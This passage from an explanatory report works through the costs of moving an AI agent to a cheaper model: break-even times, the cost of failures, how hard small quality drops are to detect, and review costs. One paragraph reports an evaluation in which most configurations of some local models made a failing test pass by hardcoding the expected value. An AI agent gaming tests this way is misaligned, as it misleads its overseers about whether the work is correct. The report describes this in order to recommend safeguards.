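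With upkeep included, the time to break even depends much more on volume. If the company handles $v$ tasks a month and spends $M$ a month on upkeep, it recovers a starting cost of $K$ after

$$\frac{K}{v \times \text{saving per task} - M}$$

months. Here is the earlier example, with $6,000 to recover, a saving of $0.30 per task and $500 a month for new eval tasks, test runs and someone's time:

| Tasks per month | Saving per month after upkeep | Time to break even |
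|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −$200 | Never |
| 2,000 | $100 | 5 years |
| 10,000 | $2,500 | 2.4 months |
| 100,000 | $29,500 | 6 days |

Without upkeep, the company with 2,000 tasks a month would have broken even in ten months. But not all of the $500 should be counted as a cost of using the cheaper model, since a company needs some of the same tests to maintain an agent that uses only a strong model.

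### Failures that reach users

A cheaper agent that fails slightly more often can lose money even at high volume. With cost $c$, success rate $p$ and failure cost $F$ as before, the true saving per task is

$$(c_{\text{old}} - c_{\text{new}}) - (p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}})\,F$$

Suppose the new agent saves $0.30 per task in model costs, but its success rate is one percentage point lower. If each failure costs $20, the net saving is only $0.10 per task, and the company needs 60,000 tasks to break even instead of 20,000. If each failure costs more than $30, the company loses money on the average task and never breaks even.

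A drop that small is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 98% to 97%, the company would need about 3,800 independent runs of each version. Comparing the versions on the same tasks would reduce that number, but a typical eval suite has far fewer tasks. An eval can therefore show no loss of quality when the true loss is big enough to cancel the saving.

A good average can also hide failures concentrated in one group of requests, as with the shop's disputed charges. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that answers 99% of requests correctly but gets every question about one kind of drug interaction wrong.

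Agents do not reliably report their own failures. In an evaluation by Mane where the honest result was a failing test, agents in 10 of 13 configurations of one family of local models made the test pass by writing the expected value into the code. Princeton's *Key Findings* reports that recent agents have become better at telling which tasks they will solve on some benchmarks and worse on others. Mane recommends having whoever wrote the specification check the result, and tracking the share of each model's work that reviewers accept without changes. A fall in that share can reveal a decline in quality that produces no error messages, for example after a provider updates a model.

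Reviews like this also cost money. If an employee paid $30 an hour spends three minutes reviewing each request in a random 2% sample, the reviews add $0.03 per request, a tenth of the $0.30 saving. At 2,000 requests a month, the sample is only 40 requests, enough to notice a collapse in quality but not a one-point drop.
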